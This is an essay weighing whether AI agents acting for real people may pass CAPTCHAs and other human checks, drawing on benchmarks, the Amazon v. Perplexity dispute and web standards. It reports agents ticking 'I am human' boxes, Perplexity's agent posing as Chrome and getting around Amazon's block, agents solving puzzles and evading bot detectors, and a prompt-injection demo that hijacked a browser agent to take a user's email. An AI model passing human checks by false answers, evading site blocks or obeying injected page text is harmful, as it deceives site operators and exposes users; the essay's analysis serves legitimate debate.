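# Should an AI agent acting for a real person be let through CAPTCHAs and other human checks?

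## What CAPTCHAs protect, and what happens when an AI agent meets one

A CAPTCHA is an automated test or scoring system that a website uses to decide whether a visitor is a person or a program. The familiar kinds show distorted letters, a grid of street photographs, or a box to tick. Site owners have used CAPTCHAs since the late 1990s, mostly to limit automated abuse, along with other human checks, which are any steps that admit people and keep programs out. AI agents now encounter these checks too. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking and typing, often at a person's request.

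When OpenTable joined the launch of OpenAI's early agent Operator, its post *Filling seats with smarter tech* gave a typical request: "Book me a table for two at Beretta tonight at 7PM." OpenTable had agreed to let that agent in. Suppose instead that the diner wants a restaurant on another booking site, which shows a box marked "Verify you are human" before confirming the table. The diner is a real person who told the agent to book the table, but is on a train and not looking at the screen. Should the agent tick the box?

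In a 2025 case reported by Futurism, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reached a checkbox of this kind partway through a user's task and clicked it, explaining that the step was "necessary to prove I'm not a bot". Site owners have started to push back. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which relays a report from The Verge, contrasts agent makers' promises of dinner reservations and new shoes with websites that turn the agents away. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the booking platform Resy has banned bots outright after agents swarmed its restaurants.

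The delegated-human argument holds that the agent may tick the box because a real, authorized person is behind it, which is all the check was meant to ensure. On the opposite view, the site's operator is asking whether the visitor is automated and is owed a true answer, even if the agent's task is harmless. An intermediate view is that agents should declare themselves and prove whom they act for, for example with signed requests, which carry a cryptographic signature showing which company sent them. How plausible each view seems depends a good deal on what the check is for.

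### A task easy for people and hard for programs

*Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) traces the technique to 1997, when the search engine AltaVista added a distorted-text test to the form that let anyone submit a web address for indexing. Four computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon and IBM coined the name in 2000. Their 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues), defined a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs cannot.

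The word "current" matters because nobody can prove that a program will fail a test that people pass. As the four point out, the human brain is a sort of program that passes it. So they borrowed an approach from cryptography, where a code is considered secure on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and assumed that some problem in AI is hard.

A visitor's success on a test is the probability that the test accepts that visitor. A test is $(\alpha, \beta)$-human executable if at least a share $\alpha$ of people have success greater than $\beta$. It is an $(\alpha, \beta, \eta)$-CAPTCHA if, in addition, anyone with a program whose success is greater than $\eta$ could use it to solve an AI problem that specialists agree is hard. The test's security depends on the gap between $\beta$, the level that people exceed, and $\eta$, the level that programs are not expected to exceed.

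A small gap will do, because a site can repeat the test. If the best program passes one time in ten, asking twice cuts its chances to one in a hundred. Some people will slip up as well, so the site asks for a certain number of passes out of $m$ rounds, and von Ahn and colleagues showed that the number of rounds needed to push the error rate below $\varepsilon$ grows as

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{1}{(\beta-\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

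Halve the gap and the visitor has to sit through about four times as many rounds. Close it and no number of rounds helps.

Software now solves distorted text more reliably than people do. Rijo cites a 2023 study by Searles, Tsudik and colleagues with 1,400 participants, in which people solved distorted text 50% to 84% of the time and automated solvers came near 100%. If attempts are independent, a site that required three correct answers in a row would admit almost every automated solver but only 13% to 59% of people. The inventors of CAPTCHAs partly expected this, writing that many AI researchers thought all hard AI problems would eventually be solved. They saw a benefit either way, because either the test works or someone has solved a useful problem.

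### From puzzles to scores

The industry responded by moving away from puzzles. In December 2014 Google replaced the default challenge in reCAPTCHA, its widely used product, with a tickbox and a risk analysis that runs in the background. In October 2018 it released version 3, which has no tickbox.

With version 3, a script on the page produces a short-lived token when the visitor does something such as log in or submit a form. The site's server sends the token to Google with a secret key and gets back a score between 0.0 and 1.0, where values near 1.0 mean the visitor is probably a person. According to Rijo, most sites treat 0.5 as the cut-off. Scores like this can draw on the visitor's behaviour, such as the path of the cursor and the rhythm of scrolling and typing. They can also draw on details of the visitor's setup, such as the browser, the type of device, the reputation of the network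 address and, in Google's case, any Google cookies already present.

Scoring visits instead of setting puzzles is much easier on people. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, reported that its low-friction check, Turnstile, cut the average time in a challenge from 32 seconds to about one. But a score only estimates how closely a visit resembles past visits by people, while a puzzle tests whether the visitor can do something that programs can't.

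Some newer checks don't test whether the visitor is human, even indirectly. Apple's devices can confirm to a site that the hardware is genuine. Anubis, a tool adopted by the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg, makes the visitor's browser do a small computation before the page loads. A program on a real computer can pass Anubis, but it has to use computing time for every page, which is almost nothing for one reader and quite a lot for a mass crawler.

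### What the test stands in for

Anubis makes explicit that most site owners want to limit abuse and don't care for its own sake whether a visitor is human. This has been true since the first CAPTCHAs, which limited abuse by requiring human effort, making it slow and expensive.

Most of the uses for CAPTCHAs that von Ahn and colleagues listed in 2003 involved programs that did harm by acting at high speed. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT each wrote programs that voted for their own school thousands of times. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Bots were also registering thousands of accounts a minute with free email services, and programs could try every possible password on a login system. A single automated vote, sign-up or login would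 have hurt nobody, but programs could repeat them far faster than a person can type.

Most of the uses on the list are about limiting volume, but one is not. Some sites did not want search engines to index them at all, and CAPTCHAs were proposed as a way to enforce that, because the standard "no bots" tag on a web page works only if crawlers obey it. The owners of these sites object to a program reading the page even once.

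Rijo describes the premise as economic. The task should be easy for a person but expensive to automate, so that anyone acting at machine speed has to bear the expense. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, describe it in terms of time and attention, which every human action uses up and a script does not. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, says they still raise attackers' costs and slow attacks down. But solving them has become very cheap. One commercial service advertises solutions to image puzzles at $0.50 to $1.00 per thousand and to the older reCAPTCHA version 2 at $1.00 to $2.99, so getting past the puzzles guarding ten thousand fake accounts would cost an attacker $30 at most. That may still deter a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message, but it won't deter a ticket reseller.

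Four harms account for most of what site owners are trying to prevent.

- Spam is unwanted messages or form entries sent in bulk. A program might fill in a newsletter's sign-up form thousands of times; the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus has recommended CAPTCHAs on such forms since 2016.
- Scalping is using automation to take scarce goods ahead of other people, usually to resell them, as when a program buys up a concert's best seats in the first minute of sale.
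- Scraping is automated copying of a site's content. A rival shop's crawler that copies every product page and price each night is scraping.
- Account fraud means creating fake accounts or taking over real ones. The bots that registered free email addresses by the thousand did the former, and a program guessing passwords attempts the latter.

A site can use the same puzzle to guard against a different kind of abuse on a comment form, a checkout, a search box or a login page, but the visitor sees only a request to prove they are human.

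### Agents that act for someone

The diner's agent is a delegated agent: it carries out a task that a real, authorized person gave it. The term covers both good and bad tasks, since a ticket reseller can authorize an agent too, but it excludes programs that crawl the web for a company's own purposes.

Where the agent runs makes a practical difference. A local agent works in the user's own browser, while a cloud agent works from the servers of its operator, the company that runs or supplies it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the resulting problem for websites: agents act for millions of people, but the website deals with an intermediary and can't see the user behind it.

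For a scoring system this probably means that the same errand can look like two quite different visits. A local agent arrives with the user's cookies, logged-in session and home network address, so many of the signals are the user's own. A cloud agent arrives from a data centre, perhaps alongside thousands of other people's agents, and from outside that looks a lot like a bot farm. The diner might get the table with one product and a refusal with another. (Local agents raise a difficulty of their own, since the site may not notice them at all, and that is part of the background to Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent.)

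Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes sites that block agents for security reasons, sites whose systems mistake them for scrapers, and sites that exclude them on purpose. The mistakes are easy to understand, because most site owners have no quick way to tell which programs are acting for a real person, and programs generate much of the traffic. They made 57.4% of all requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026, according to figures quoted by Rijo.

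### How agents fare now

The most detailed measurements of agents facing CAPTCHAs come from *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), a benchmark by Song, Su and colleagues (2026). Its ten families of puzzle include reading distorted text, clicking icons in a given order, dragging a slider or jigsaw piece into place, restoring scrambled tiles, and picking the images that belong to a category. *HLL* tested eight AI models as agents. Each saw the page, clicked or dragged, saw the result, and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of steps or time.

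The researchers then made the conditions more realistic in three ways. They surrounded the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading page content, made the puzzle itself harder, and added behaviour checks, under which a right answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were a valid way of reaching it. The table gives average success rates in percent. The harder versions cover five of the ten families and the behaviour checks cover eight.

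| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzle | Behaviour checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
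| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Distorted text, the original CAPTCHA, no longer works as a barrier, since the top five models read it correctly between 98% and 100% of the time. Checking behaviour as well as answers made a large difference, as the last column shows. Claude Opus 4.6 aligned the slider 98% of the time when only the answer counted, but 10% of the time when the drag also had to meet behaviour rules. On tile restoration, it fell from 97% to zero. This gives some support to the industry's move from puzzles to behaviour, though Song and colleagues wrote the behaviour rules themselves and say they did not try to reproduce a full commercial detection system.

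They conclude that agents are not yet reliable stand-ins for people at such checks. That is fair for ordinary users, since a diner whose agent fails three times in four will book the table by hand. But one success in four would be enough for a spammer making a million attempts.

These models are also well behind today's best. In *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까*, written for the Korean news agency Yonhap, 심 (2026) reports that an OpenAI developer used GPT-6 Astra to finish all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Its tasks include reading warped text, drawing a circle, keeping a rhythm and parking a car. The game protects no website, so the result is evidence of skill with a screen and a mouse, not of the ability to get past a deployed security system. For comparison, a purpose-built solver described at the USENIX Security conference in 2025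 solved 60.7% of 2,600 visual puzzles of 26 types.

Progress has still been uneven. In September 2026 Anthropic published a security report with a log of one of its most capable Claude models attempting a simple image puzzle, in which it had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. The model went over the same pictures repeatedly without choosing one, and the challenge expired. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, and Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, both covered the case. It is a single case, and it mostly shows that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how it will do on a particular puzzle.

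Many sites now rely on invisible scoring as well as puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five systems that judge visitors in the background: Google's reCAPTCHA v3, hCaptcha's passive mode, FingerprintJS Pro, Cloudflare Turnstile and Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human. The testers ran scripted bots, browser automation tools and AI agents through five tasks, including a sign-up form, a survey and a product review. Each type of visitor tried each task ten times, so every system faced 150 automated sessions. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Proof of Human had the highest rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. FingerprintJS Pro and Turnstile, which rely mainly on device and network signals, came last. When ChatGPT's agent filled in the sign-up form, it passed reCAPTCHA v3 but was flagged by Proof of Human.

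The two authors founded the company that sells the winning product, and they chose the tasks and the criteria, so the ranking deserves little weight. The overall rates also combine AI agents with simple scripts, and ten repeats of one bot on one form are hardly ten independent observations. Nobody measured how often each system flags real people, which makes a high detection rate hard to interpret, since a system that flagged everybody would score 100%. The hCaptcha figure is an upper bound because many agents declined to attempt the puzzle and the testers counted those sessions as caught, although most agents could solve it easily when they tried. The results still support a more modest finding that off-the-shelf automation, with no special effort at concealment, got past all five systems at least some of the time, including the authors' own.

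Agents still behave differently from people in ways that close observation can detect. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by twelve people, six kinds of scripted bot and three kinds of agent. Their classifiers used 40 features that a website could observe and, on tasks held out from training, sorted visits into the right group 95.8% of the time on average. The sample included only twelve people and three kinds of agent, so the rate would presumably be lower on a busy public site.

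Passing a check is weaker evidence that a visitor is human when programs often pass too. Suppose half of the visitors reaching a check are programs and 90% of people pass. If 10% of programs also pass, nine in ten passes come from people. At 45%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate when the researchers checked its behaviour, the share falls to two in three. At 90%, Claude Opus 4.6's rate on clean pages, it falls to one in two, the same as the share of people among all visitors, so the test gives the site no new information. A pass may still be some evidence of a human on a well-made check, but it no longer shows that one is present.

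## The case that a delegated agent should count as its user

Proponents of the delegated-human argument say that a site never needed a person at the screen, so it doesn't have to look harder for people when it can no longer tell them from programs. The argument has four premises.

1. Sites use human checks to prevent certain harms, chiefly spam, scalping, scraping and account fraud. (Factual)
2. An agent doing one authorized person's ordinary task causes none of those harms. (Factual)
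3. Nobody should apply a rule to a case where its purpose is absent. (Moral)
4. If a site applies its rule to such a case anyway, the visitor may go by their own judgement and get past it. (Moral)

It follows that the diner's agent may tick the box, just as the diner would.

Defenders seldom spell out the last premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Someone could agree that the booking site ought to admit the diner's agent and still think that only the site can make the exception. Most of us want a driver to wait at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning, even though the light is doing no good, because drivers who decide for themselves when a light matters will sometimes decide wrongly. Ticket resellers, too, may well think of their errands as ordinary. But running a red light breaks a law that protects lives, which is much more serious than getting past a private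 company's tickbox filter to book a table. The premise seems plausible only where a mistake would do the site little harm.

The premise about purposes is also not purely factual. Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for the user. In its complaint, quoted in Eric Rescorla's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* on Educated Guesswork, Amazon says it wants agents to identify themselves so that it can protect customers' data and the individualized shopping experience it has spent decades building. Perplexity told the appeal court that the real reason was advertising. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity's brief points to internal Amazon complaints that advertisers don't pay to have their ads shown to automated agents. Amazon's advertising brought in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

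If one of a site's purposes is to show advertisements to people, an agent frustrates that purpose even when its errand is harmless. Anyone who argues that the agent should count as its user has to reply that this purpose doesn't count, because a shop may keep out fraudsters but isn't entitled to its customers' attention. The argument therefore depends on a moral claim, which may be right and which people who use ad blockers presumably accept.

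Perplexity told the court that Amazon had shown no actual harm after eight months of the assistant's operation. According to the brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon had provided no declaration from a dissatisfied customer and no data showing lost sales, among other things. This is one party's description of the evidence at an early stage of the case, so it is limited evidence that the assistant caused no harm.

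The more serious doubt is whether the agent will keep doing its user's task. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Rescorla describes a demonstration by Brave, another browser maker, in which a user asked Comet to summarize a page on Reddit. The attacker ended up with control of the user's Perplexity account and took email from their Gmail. A hijacked agent is no longer acting for its user, though it is still logged in to the site as the same customer. Rescorla replies that ordinary browser bugs can be just as damaging, and that nobody sues browser makers over those. This is a fair point about Amazon's motives, but the premise that an agent acts for its user still holds only if nobody has hijacked the agent.

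### How its defenders put it

Perplexity published *Agents or Bots?* (2025) after Cloudflare accused it of crawling sites by stealth. The post distinguishes crawlers, which visit millions of pages to build a database whether or not anyone has asked for the information, from user-driven agents, which fetch a page because a person has just asked a question. Perplexity says its user-driven agents neither store what they fetch nor train on it. It warns of a two-tier internet in which people's access depends on whether infrastructure companies approve of their tools.

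The distinction is real, but only the operator knows whether a page goes into one answer or into a database, so the site has to trust Perplexity's account. The post is also mostly about reading, and a program that reads a restaurant review is much easier to defend than one that places an order.

In November 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop the assistant in its Comet browser from shopping in Amazon's store. Perplexity responded with a post called *Bullying is Not Innovation*. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes the post's central claim: "User agents are exactly that: agents of the user." PPC Land reports that in its appeal brief, Perplexity argued that account holders had authorized the assistant to use their own information, and that the assistant sends Perplexity nothing the user can't see in the browser window. According to Perplexity,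 the assistant can't log in by itself and needs further approval from the user to make a purchase. Perplexity also said that a Comet user's visit to Amazon is no more a visit by Perplexity than a Safari user's visit is a visit by Apple.

Much of this depends on Comet being a local agent. The comparison with Safari would fit a cloud agent badly, however innocent the errand.

Rescorla is unusual in mentioning CAPTCHAs, though he does so only briefly. Amazon had complained that Comet covertly poses as a human customer. Rescorla takes this to mean that the agent does what a user would do, and maybe claims to be human at a CAPTCHA, "but of course that's the whole point of agentic browsing". His case rests on a more general point about control. People install Comet on purpose, because they would rather shop its way than Amazon's. He argues that if a site's terms can require an agent to identify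 itself, the same reasoning would let a site ban ad blockers and then sue any browser maker that didn't disclose one.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a similar argument in court with Mozilla and three other organizations. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, argue that the visitor is the user because only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. They also warn that a ruling for Amazon would let websites forbid password managers and screen readers, and they cite a legal threat that Facebook sent in 2020 to the makers of a browser that changed how Facebook looked. The appeal court agreed in August 2026 that the user is the one who accesses the site, with the agent's help.

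But the brief defends far more than delegated agents. One of its examples is a study of Airbnb in which researchers used browser automation to send inquiries to hosts, and found hosts 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The study was valuable, but the researchers weren't trying to book a room. An argument based on the user's choice of software covers programs like theirs, regardless of how many requests they send or what the check is for. The delegated-human argument applies only when the program is running an errand for a person, so one can accept either argument and reject the other.

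### The browser as the user's agent

All these versions draw on an old idea in the design of the web. Its technical standards call a browser a "user agent" because it stands between the person and the site and works for the person. The browser can enlarge a page's text, block its trackers or translate it without the site's permission.

The Internet Architecture Board oversees the technical direction of Internet standards. Its document *The Internet is for End Users* (Nottingham, 2020) says that when end users' interests conflict with those of other parties, the people who write Internet standards should favour the end users. It adds that an end user may be at the keyboard or may have software representing them, a description that seems to fit a delegated agent. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, also puts users first. Its *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026)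 ranks their needs above those of page authors, followed by browser makers, specification writers and, last, theoretical purity.

W3C's draft *Web User Agents* (August 2026) explicitly counts generative AI systems that act on websites for a person as user agents. It gives every user agent duties of protection, honesty and loyalty to the user. Honesty here means telling the user what is going on, and the draft doesn't require a user agent to be candid with the site.

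This is good support for the idea that an agent should put its user first, but much weaker support for letting it pass CAPTCHAs.

These documents are written to help standards designers decide which features to build into the web. A rule for designers doesn't obviously give a visitor any rights against a particular restaurant. The W3C also says that its ranking isn't absolute, and the draft on user agents is a work in progress that the W3C hasn't endorsed.

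Putting users first doesn't settle whose needs should prevail when users conflict, as when two people want the same restaurant table tonight. Nottingham counts sellers and publishers as possible end users, along with buyers and readers, and asks designers to minimize the harm where end users' needs conflict.

The tradition also mostly concerns what happens to a page after the site has sent it. Users enlarge text or hide advertisements on their own machines. A CAPTCHA comes earlier, before the site sends the page or accepts the booking, and a user's freedom to rearrange what they receive doesn't entitle them to receive it. Defenders can answer that sites have always had to serve whatever browser turned up, which is more or less true historically, but a human check is the one step where the site requires the person rather than the software.

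The W3C draft leaves room for the opposing view. Under the draft, a user agent may help its user make a credible commitment to a page in exchange for that page's services, and keeping the commitment isn't disloyal. Declaring oneself an agent could be such a commitment. *The W3C TAG Meeting in London, March 2026* (Flanagan, 2026) lists how the web should tell apart humans, bots and agents acting for users among the questions that the W3C's architecture group was still discussing.

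### The human assistant

At the appeal hearing, one of the judges suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key to Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he added, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Perplexity prefers the analogy of an employee, and says an AI assistant works just like a human one. Rescorla likes this comparison too. Executives routinely have someone to do their clerical chores, and he thinks getting that kind of help for $100 a month would greatly improve many people's lives.

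Comparing an AI agent to a human assistant works well for authority and responsibility. When an executive's assistant books a table, the restaurant doesn't mind that the executive never used the website. The reservation is in the executive's name, so the restaurant knows who is responsible if nobody turns up. Requiring people to make their own bookings would be odd, and exempting only those who can pay an assistant would be a little unfair.

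The comparison with a human assistant works less well at the CAPTCHA itself. An assistant who ticks "I am human" is telling the truth, and is also spending the bit of human time that the check was designed to require. At the old average of 32 seconds a challenge, someone working an eight-hour day could complete only 900, and would want to be paid for it. An agent's operator can run a thousand copies at once, which removes that limit. Resy's trouble with booking agents shows how this can cause problems even if every agent is on an ordinary errand. When trying for a table takes almost no effort, many more people will try, and they will try more often.

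Amazon instead compares Comet to food-delivery apps, which deal with restaurants on customers' behalf. In a press statement reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it argues that those apps operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a cloud agent better than a local one like Comet's assistant. In its brief, Perplexity also accuses Amazon of not following its own advice, saying that Amazon's "Buy for Me" tool buys from other retailers' sites, often without the retailer knowing. If true, that is embarrassing for Amazon, but it doesn't show that the practice is acceptable.

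Human assistants who book restaurant tables usually say whom they are calling for. Nobody thinks less of them for it, and they mostly get the table. The comparison therefore supports letting AI agents do the same task, but not letting them keep quiet about being AI.

### The blind user's software

Now suppose that the diner is blind, and that the booking site requires visitors to pick out the photographs with traffic lights. A screen reader, which speaks a page aloud, can't help, because describing each picture would give away the answer. Only some sites offer an audio version. The check is supposed to admit visitors like this diner, but it blocks them for a reason unrelated to abuse. If an agent can read the pictures and finish the booking, it is correcting the site's mistake.

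The W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* tells designers not to give sites any means of detecting assistive technology, because a site that can detect it can deny or restrict service to the person using it. The same document says to conceal private browsing mode, which some people use for their own safety. These rules are a respectable precedent for withholding facts about a visitor's software from a site, and the precedent seems relevant to agents. People don't consider it a lie when a screen reader doesn't identify itself. Mozilla's vision for the web, which Rescorla quotes, says that people who browse with assistive technology need not ask the site's permission.

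The parallel with screen readers has limits. A screen reader conveys the page to a person who then decides and acts, while an agent decides and acts itself, at least between instructions. An agent can also let one person place fifty orders, which a screen reader can't. And the use of assistive technology is concealed because it is sensitive information, often about vulnerable people. Most people who send an agent to book dinner are just busy, so an exemption for blind users wouldn't extend to them.

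The privacy worry may also shrink as more people use agents. Declaring an agent would reveal a disability if only blind people used them, but it would reveal almost nothing about the user if everybody did. Users would still risk being refused, which is far worse for some than for others. A sighted diner whose agent is turned away can book by hand, but a blind diner facing a visual puzzle may not be able to.

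There is little direct evidence on how well agents work for disabled people. In one of TetraLogical's *Assistive Technology posts*, Léonie Watson describes shopping for clothes as a blind person. She says a personal shopping assistant is about the only way to do it independently in a department store, and few stores provide one, which leaves shopping online. Her account shows why an agent would be worth having, but not how often agents succeed where screen readers fail, or how often sites block them. If both happen often, that would be a strong reason for sites to provide another way in. It would also justify a blind person's agent in getting past a puzzle that its user has no other way to pass, though it wouldn't settle the case of the diner on the train.

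### How narrow the argument has to be

Given these objections, the argument holds only in a fairly narrow set of cases. An agent may pass a human check when it acts for one person, on one ordinary task, at a volume the person could have managed by hand, and when that person is answerable for the result.

The argument fails if any of these conditions is missing. A real person has to be directing the agent, and traffic from a customer's computer doesn't guarantee this. Rescorla points out that a browser's vendor could send it commands unrelated to anything the user asked for. The limit on volume matters because speed is most of what made bots harmful. Someone also has to be answerable, so that a fake order or a missed restaurant reservation has consequences for somebody. Comet's requirement that users log in themselves and approve each purchase helps here. An agent that could charge a saved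 card without approval would be harder to defend.

Even under this narrow version of the argument, the site can't verify that an agent meets the conditions, because a patient scalper with a few hundred accounts can produce visits that each look like one person's errand. The argument may show that the diner does nothing wrong, but not that the site is wrong to block the diner's agent when it can't distinguish that agent from a scalper.

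The argument also doesn't cover several common uses. An agent that checks for a cancellation every ten seconds from noon until seven makes 2,520 requests for one dinner, which no diner would do by hand. Copying a shop's whole catalogue to find the best price is scraping, even if the person only wants one kettle. Filling in a paid survey or writing a product review is a single task at human volume, but it is meant to collect the person's own opinion, so the check still serves its purpose. The same is true of an online exam, and of a site whose owner objects to any program reading it.

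The case for counting an agent as its user covers an agent that books a diner a table for two at seven, but not one that reserves tables at four restaurants while the diner decides, though few people would call that diner a scalper.

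## The case that a site is owed an honest answer

Suppose the diner's agent meets every condition of the narrow argument. It is booking one table for one person, who will turn up and pay. On the opposing view, it still must not tick the box, because the site's operator has asked whether the visitor is a program and the agent would be giving a false answer. Similarly, a tenant who has a dog and tells the landlord otherwise has lied even if the dog does no damage, and any damage would be a separate complaint.

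On this view, the agent can still say what it is, hand the box back to the diner, or try another restaurant. People who hold the view can agree that the site's rule is silly and that the agent would do no damage, but they deny that either point justifies a false answer. Evidence that delegated agents are harmless therefore doesn't refute their view.

### What Amazon asks for

Amazon's complaint against Perplexity is the main statement of this view by a site, though it also makes other arguments. Educated Guesswork reproduces the central paragraphs, 4 to 7. In paragraph 4, Amazon says agents must identify themselves because they can act inside password-protected accounts, and that identification protects its "right to know and control who is accessing its private servers". In paragraph 5, it accuses Perplexity of passing off its agent's activity as coming from Google Chrome.

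Paragraphs 6 and 7, on hijacked assistants and the shopping experience, are about harm. A perfectly secure agent that shopped exactly as Amazon would like would remove both concerns. The claim that matters here is that Amazon is entitled to know who is in its store, whatever they are doing there, and it would apply even to that agent.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by a lawyer for Amazon shortly before the company sued Perplexity, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity agreed to stop placing customers' "Buy with Pro" orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent in its store, identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to declare the agent and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.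 An appeal court has since held that Amazon is unlikely to win its federal hacking claim (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026), but disguising an agent can be dishonest even if it is lawful.

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) requires honesty from any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. Such an agent must put its name in every request it sends. It must not hide that it is an agent, for example by copying the speed or pattern of human typing and browsing, or by completing CAPTCHAs. It must also truthfully answer any question on the site about whether it is a person or a computer.

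So Amazon wants agents to declare themselves without being asked, as well as to answer truthfully when asked directly. Requiring a truthful answer is much easier to justify. How far a site can demand an unprompted declaration is clearer if four possible grounds are considered separately: the owner's right to set terms, the need for informed consent, accountability, and a general duty not to deceive.

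### The owner's terms

The simplest reason is ownership. Amazon pays for its servers and may decide who uses them, much as a restaurant may require jackets. If a site's owner has banned undeclared agents, one that enters anyway is using someone's property without permission, even if it breaks nothing.

This argument requires an agent to declare itself unprompted only where the owner's terms say so. Such terms may be rare. *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, from the tracking service ConductAtlas, lists Amazon's clause as unique among the 352 platforms it compares. If that is roughly right, the diner's booking site has probably published no such rule, and the agent first faces the question when it reaches the checkbox.

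Published terms also bind some people more strongly than others. Amazon applies its agent rules to anyone who uses, allows or enables an agent. That includes customers, hardly any of whom will have read the rules. Perplexity, however, can't claim it didn't know them, because Amazon told it directly more than once.

The demands an owner can make are also limited, because a shop that opens to the public gives up some of its say over who comes in. But Rescorla's defence of the user's choice of software is weaker when an agent places orders, because the site then has to do something in return, such as hold a table.

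People who make the delegated-human argument can reply to the site owner that nobody should apply a rule to a case where its purpose is absent. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why a rule-maker might do so anyway. One of his examples is a restaurant with a sign saying "No dogs allowed". The owner wants to spare diners from annoyance, but the sign keeps out some dogs that would annoy nobody and lets in some people who are very annoying. Every rule is a generalization that gets some cases wrong in this way. If the waiters ignored the sign whenever a dog seemed well behaved, the restaurant would have replaced its rule with a policy of judging each dog, which would lead to mistakes and arguments.

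A site has an even better reason to refuse exceptions, because it can't see the dog. Suppose a share $p$ of the agents at its door are on harmful errands, each costing the site $h$, while each of the others brings in $b$. If the site can't tell them apart, it does better to turn them all away when

$$p\,h > (1-p)\,b.$$

If one agent in ten works for a reseller, blocking them all pays once a reseller costs the site more than nine times what an ordinary booking earns it. (The site counts only its own earnings in $b$ and leaves out the diner's convenience, so it will probably block more agents than would be best for everyone.)

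This refutes the premise that a rule should never apply where its purpose is absent. But Schauer described an asymmetry of authority, in which a rule-maker can have good reason to want obedience in every case, while a person who is rightly sure that the rule gives the wrong result in a particular case has no reason to obey it there. On this account, the site may keep its rule and block the diner's agent. The site needs a separate argument to show that the agent must comply, and in particular that it must not pretend to be a person.

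### Consent and accountability

Part of the case rests on consent. If someone uses a fake badge to pose as a gas inspector, the householder may open the door but hasn't agreed to let that person in. Amazon can say the same about an agent it mistook for a customer using Chrome.

All consent involves some ignorance, though. Amazon doesn't know whether a shopper is drunk or spending their employer's money, and nobody thinks the sale is void because the shopper kept quiet. A visitor spoils consent by hiding a fact they know would have changed the owner's answer. An agent therefore has no duty to volunteer that it is a program if the site's owner has shown no interest, but it must not conceal this when the owner has made being human a condition of entry. A human check shows the owner's interest fairly clearly, so consent counts against an agent ticking the box even on a site with no published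 terms about agents.

A visitor should have to disclose a fact only if the site's owner is entitled to act on it, not merely because it matters to the owner. Some sites would turn away people who use ad blockers if they could detect them, and a few might turn away people who use screen readers. If visitors had to disclose everything that mattered to the owner, an owner could create a duty of disclosure just by being prejudiced. Owners seem entitled to act on automation when a site is allocating scarce restaurant tables, but this is more doubtful when the site mainly wants people to see its advertisements.

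Accountability might seem to be the strongest reason for unprompted disclosure. Srinivasan (2026) argues in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that nobody can enforce rules against parties they can't identify. For example, "Buy with Pro" orders went through Perplexity's accounts, so a customer who wanted to return something risked finding that Amazon's records didn't list them as the buyer. Amazon couldn't have asked about an arrangement it didn't suspect, so it was up to the agent's operator to disclose it.

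Comet's assistant is a different case because it works in the customer's own account. Under Amazon's terms, account holders accept responsibility for everything that happens under their password, so Amazon can already hold them to account. This leaves the customer exposed. Kaba says Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. If so, a customer whose hijacked agent buys the wrong things is responsible to Amazon for the purchases and may get nothing from Perplexity. Knowing that an agent was involved would still help Amazon's investigators, who could then spot the same attack on many other customers.

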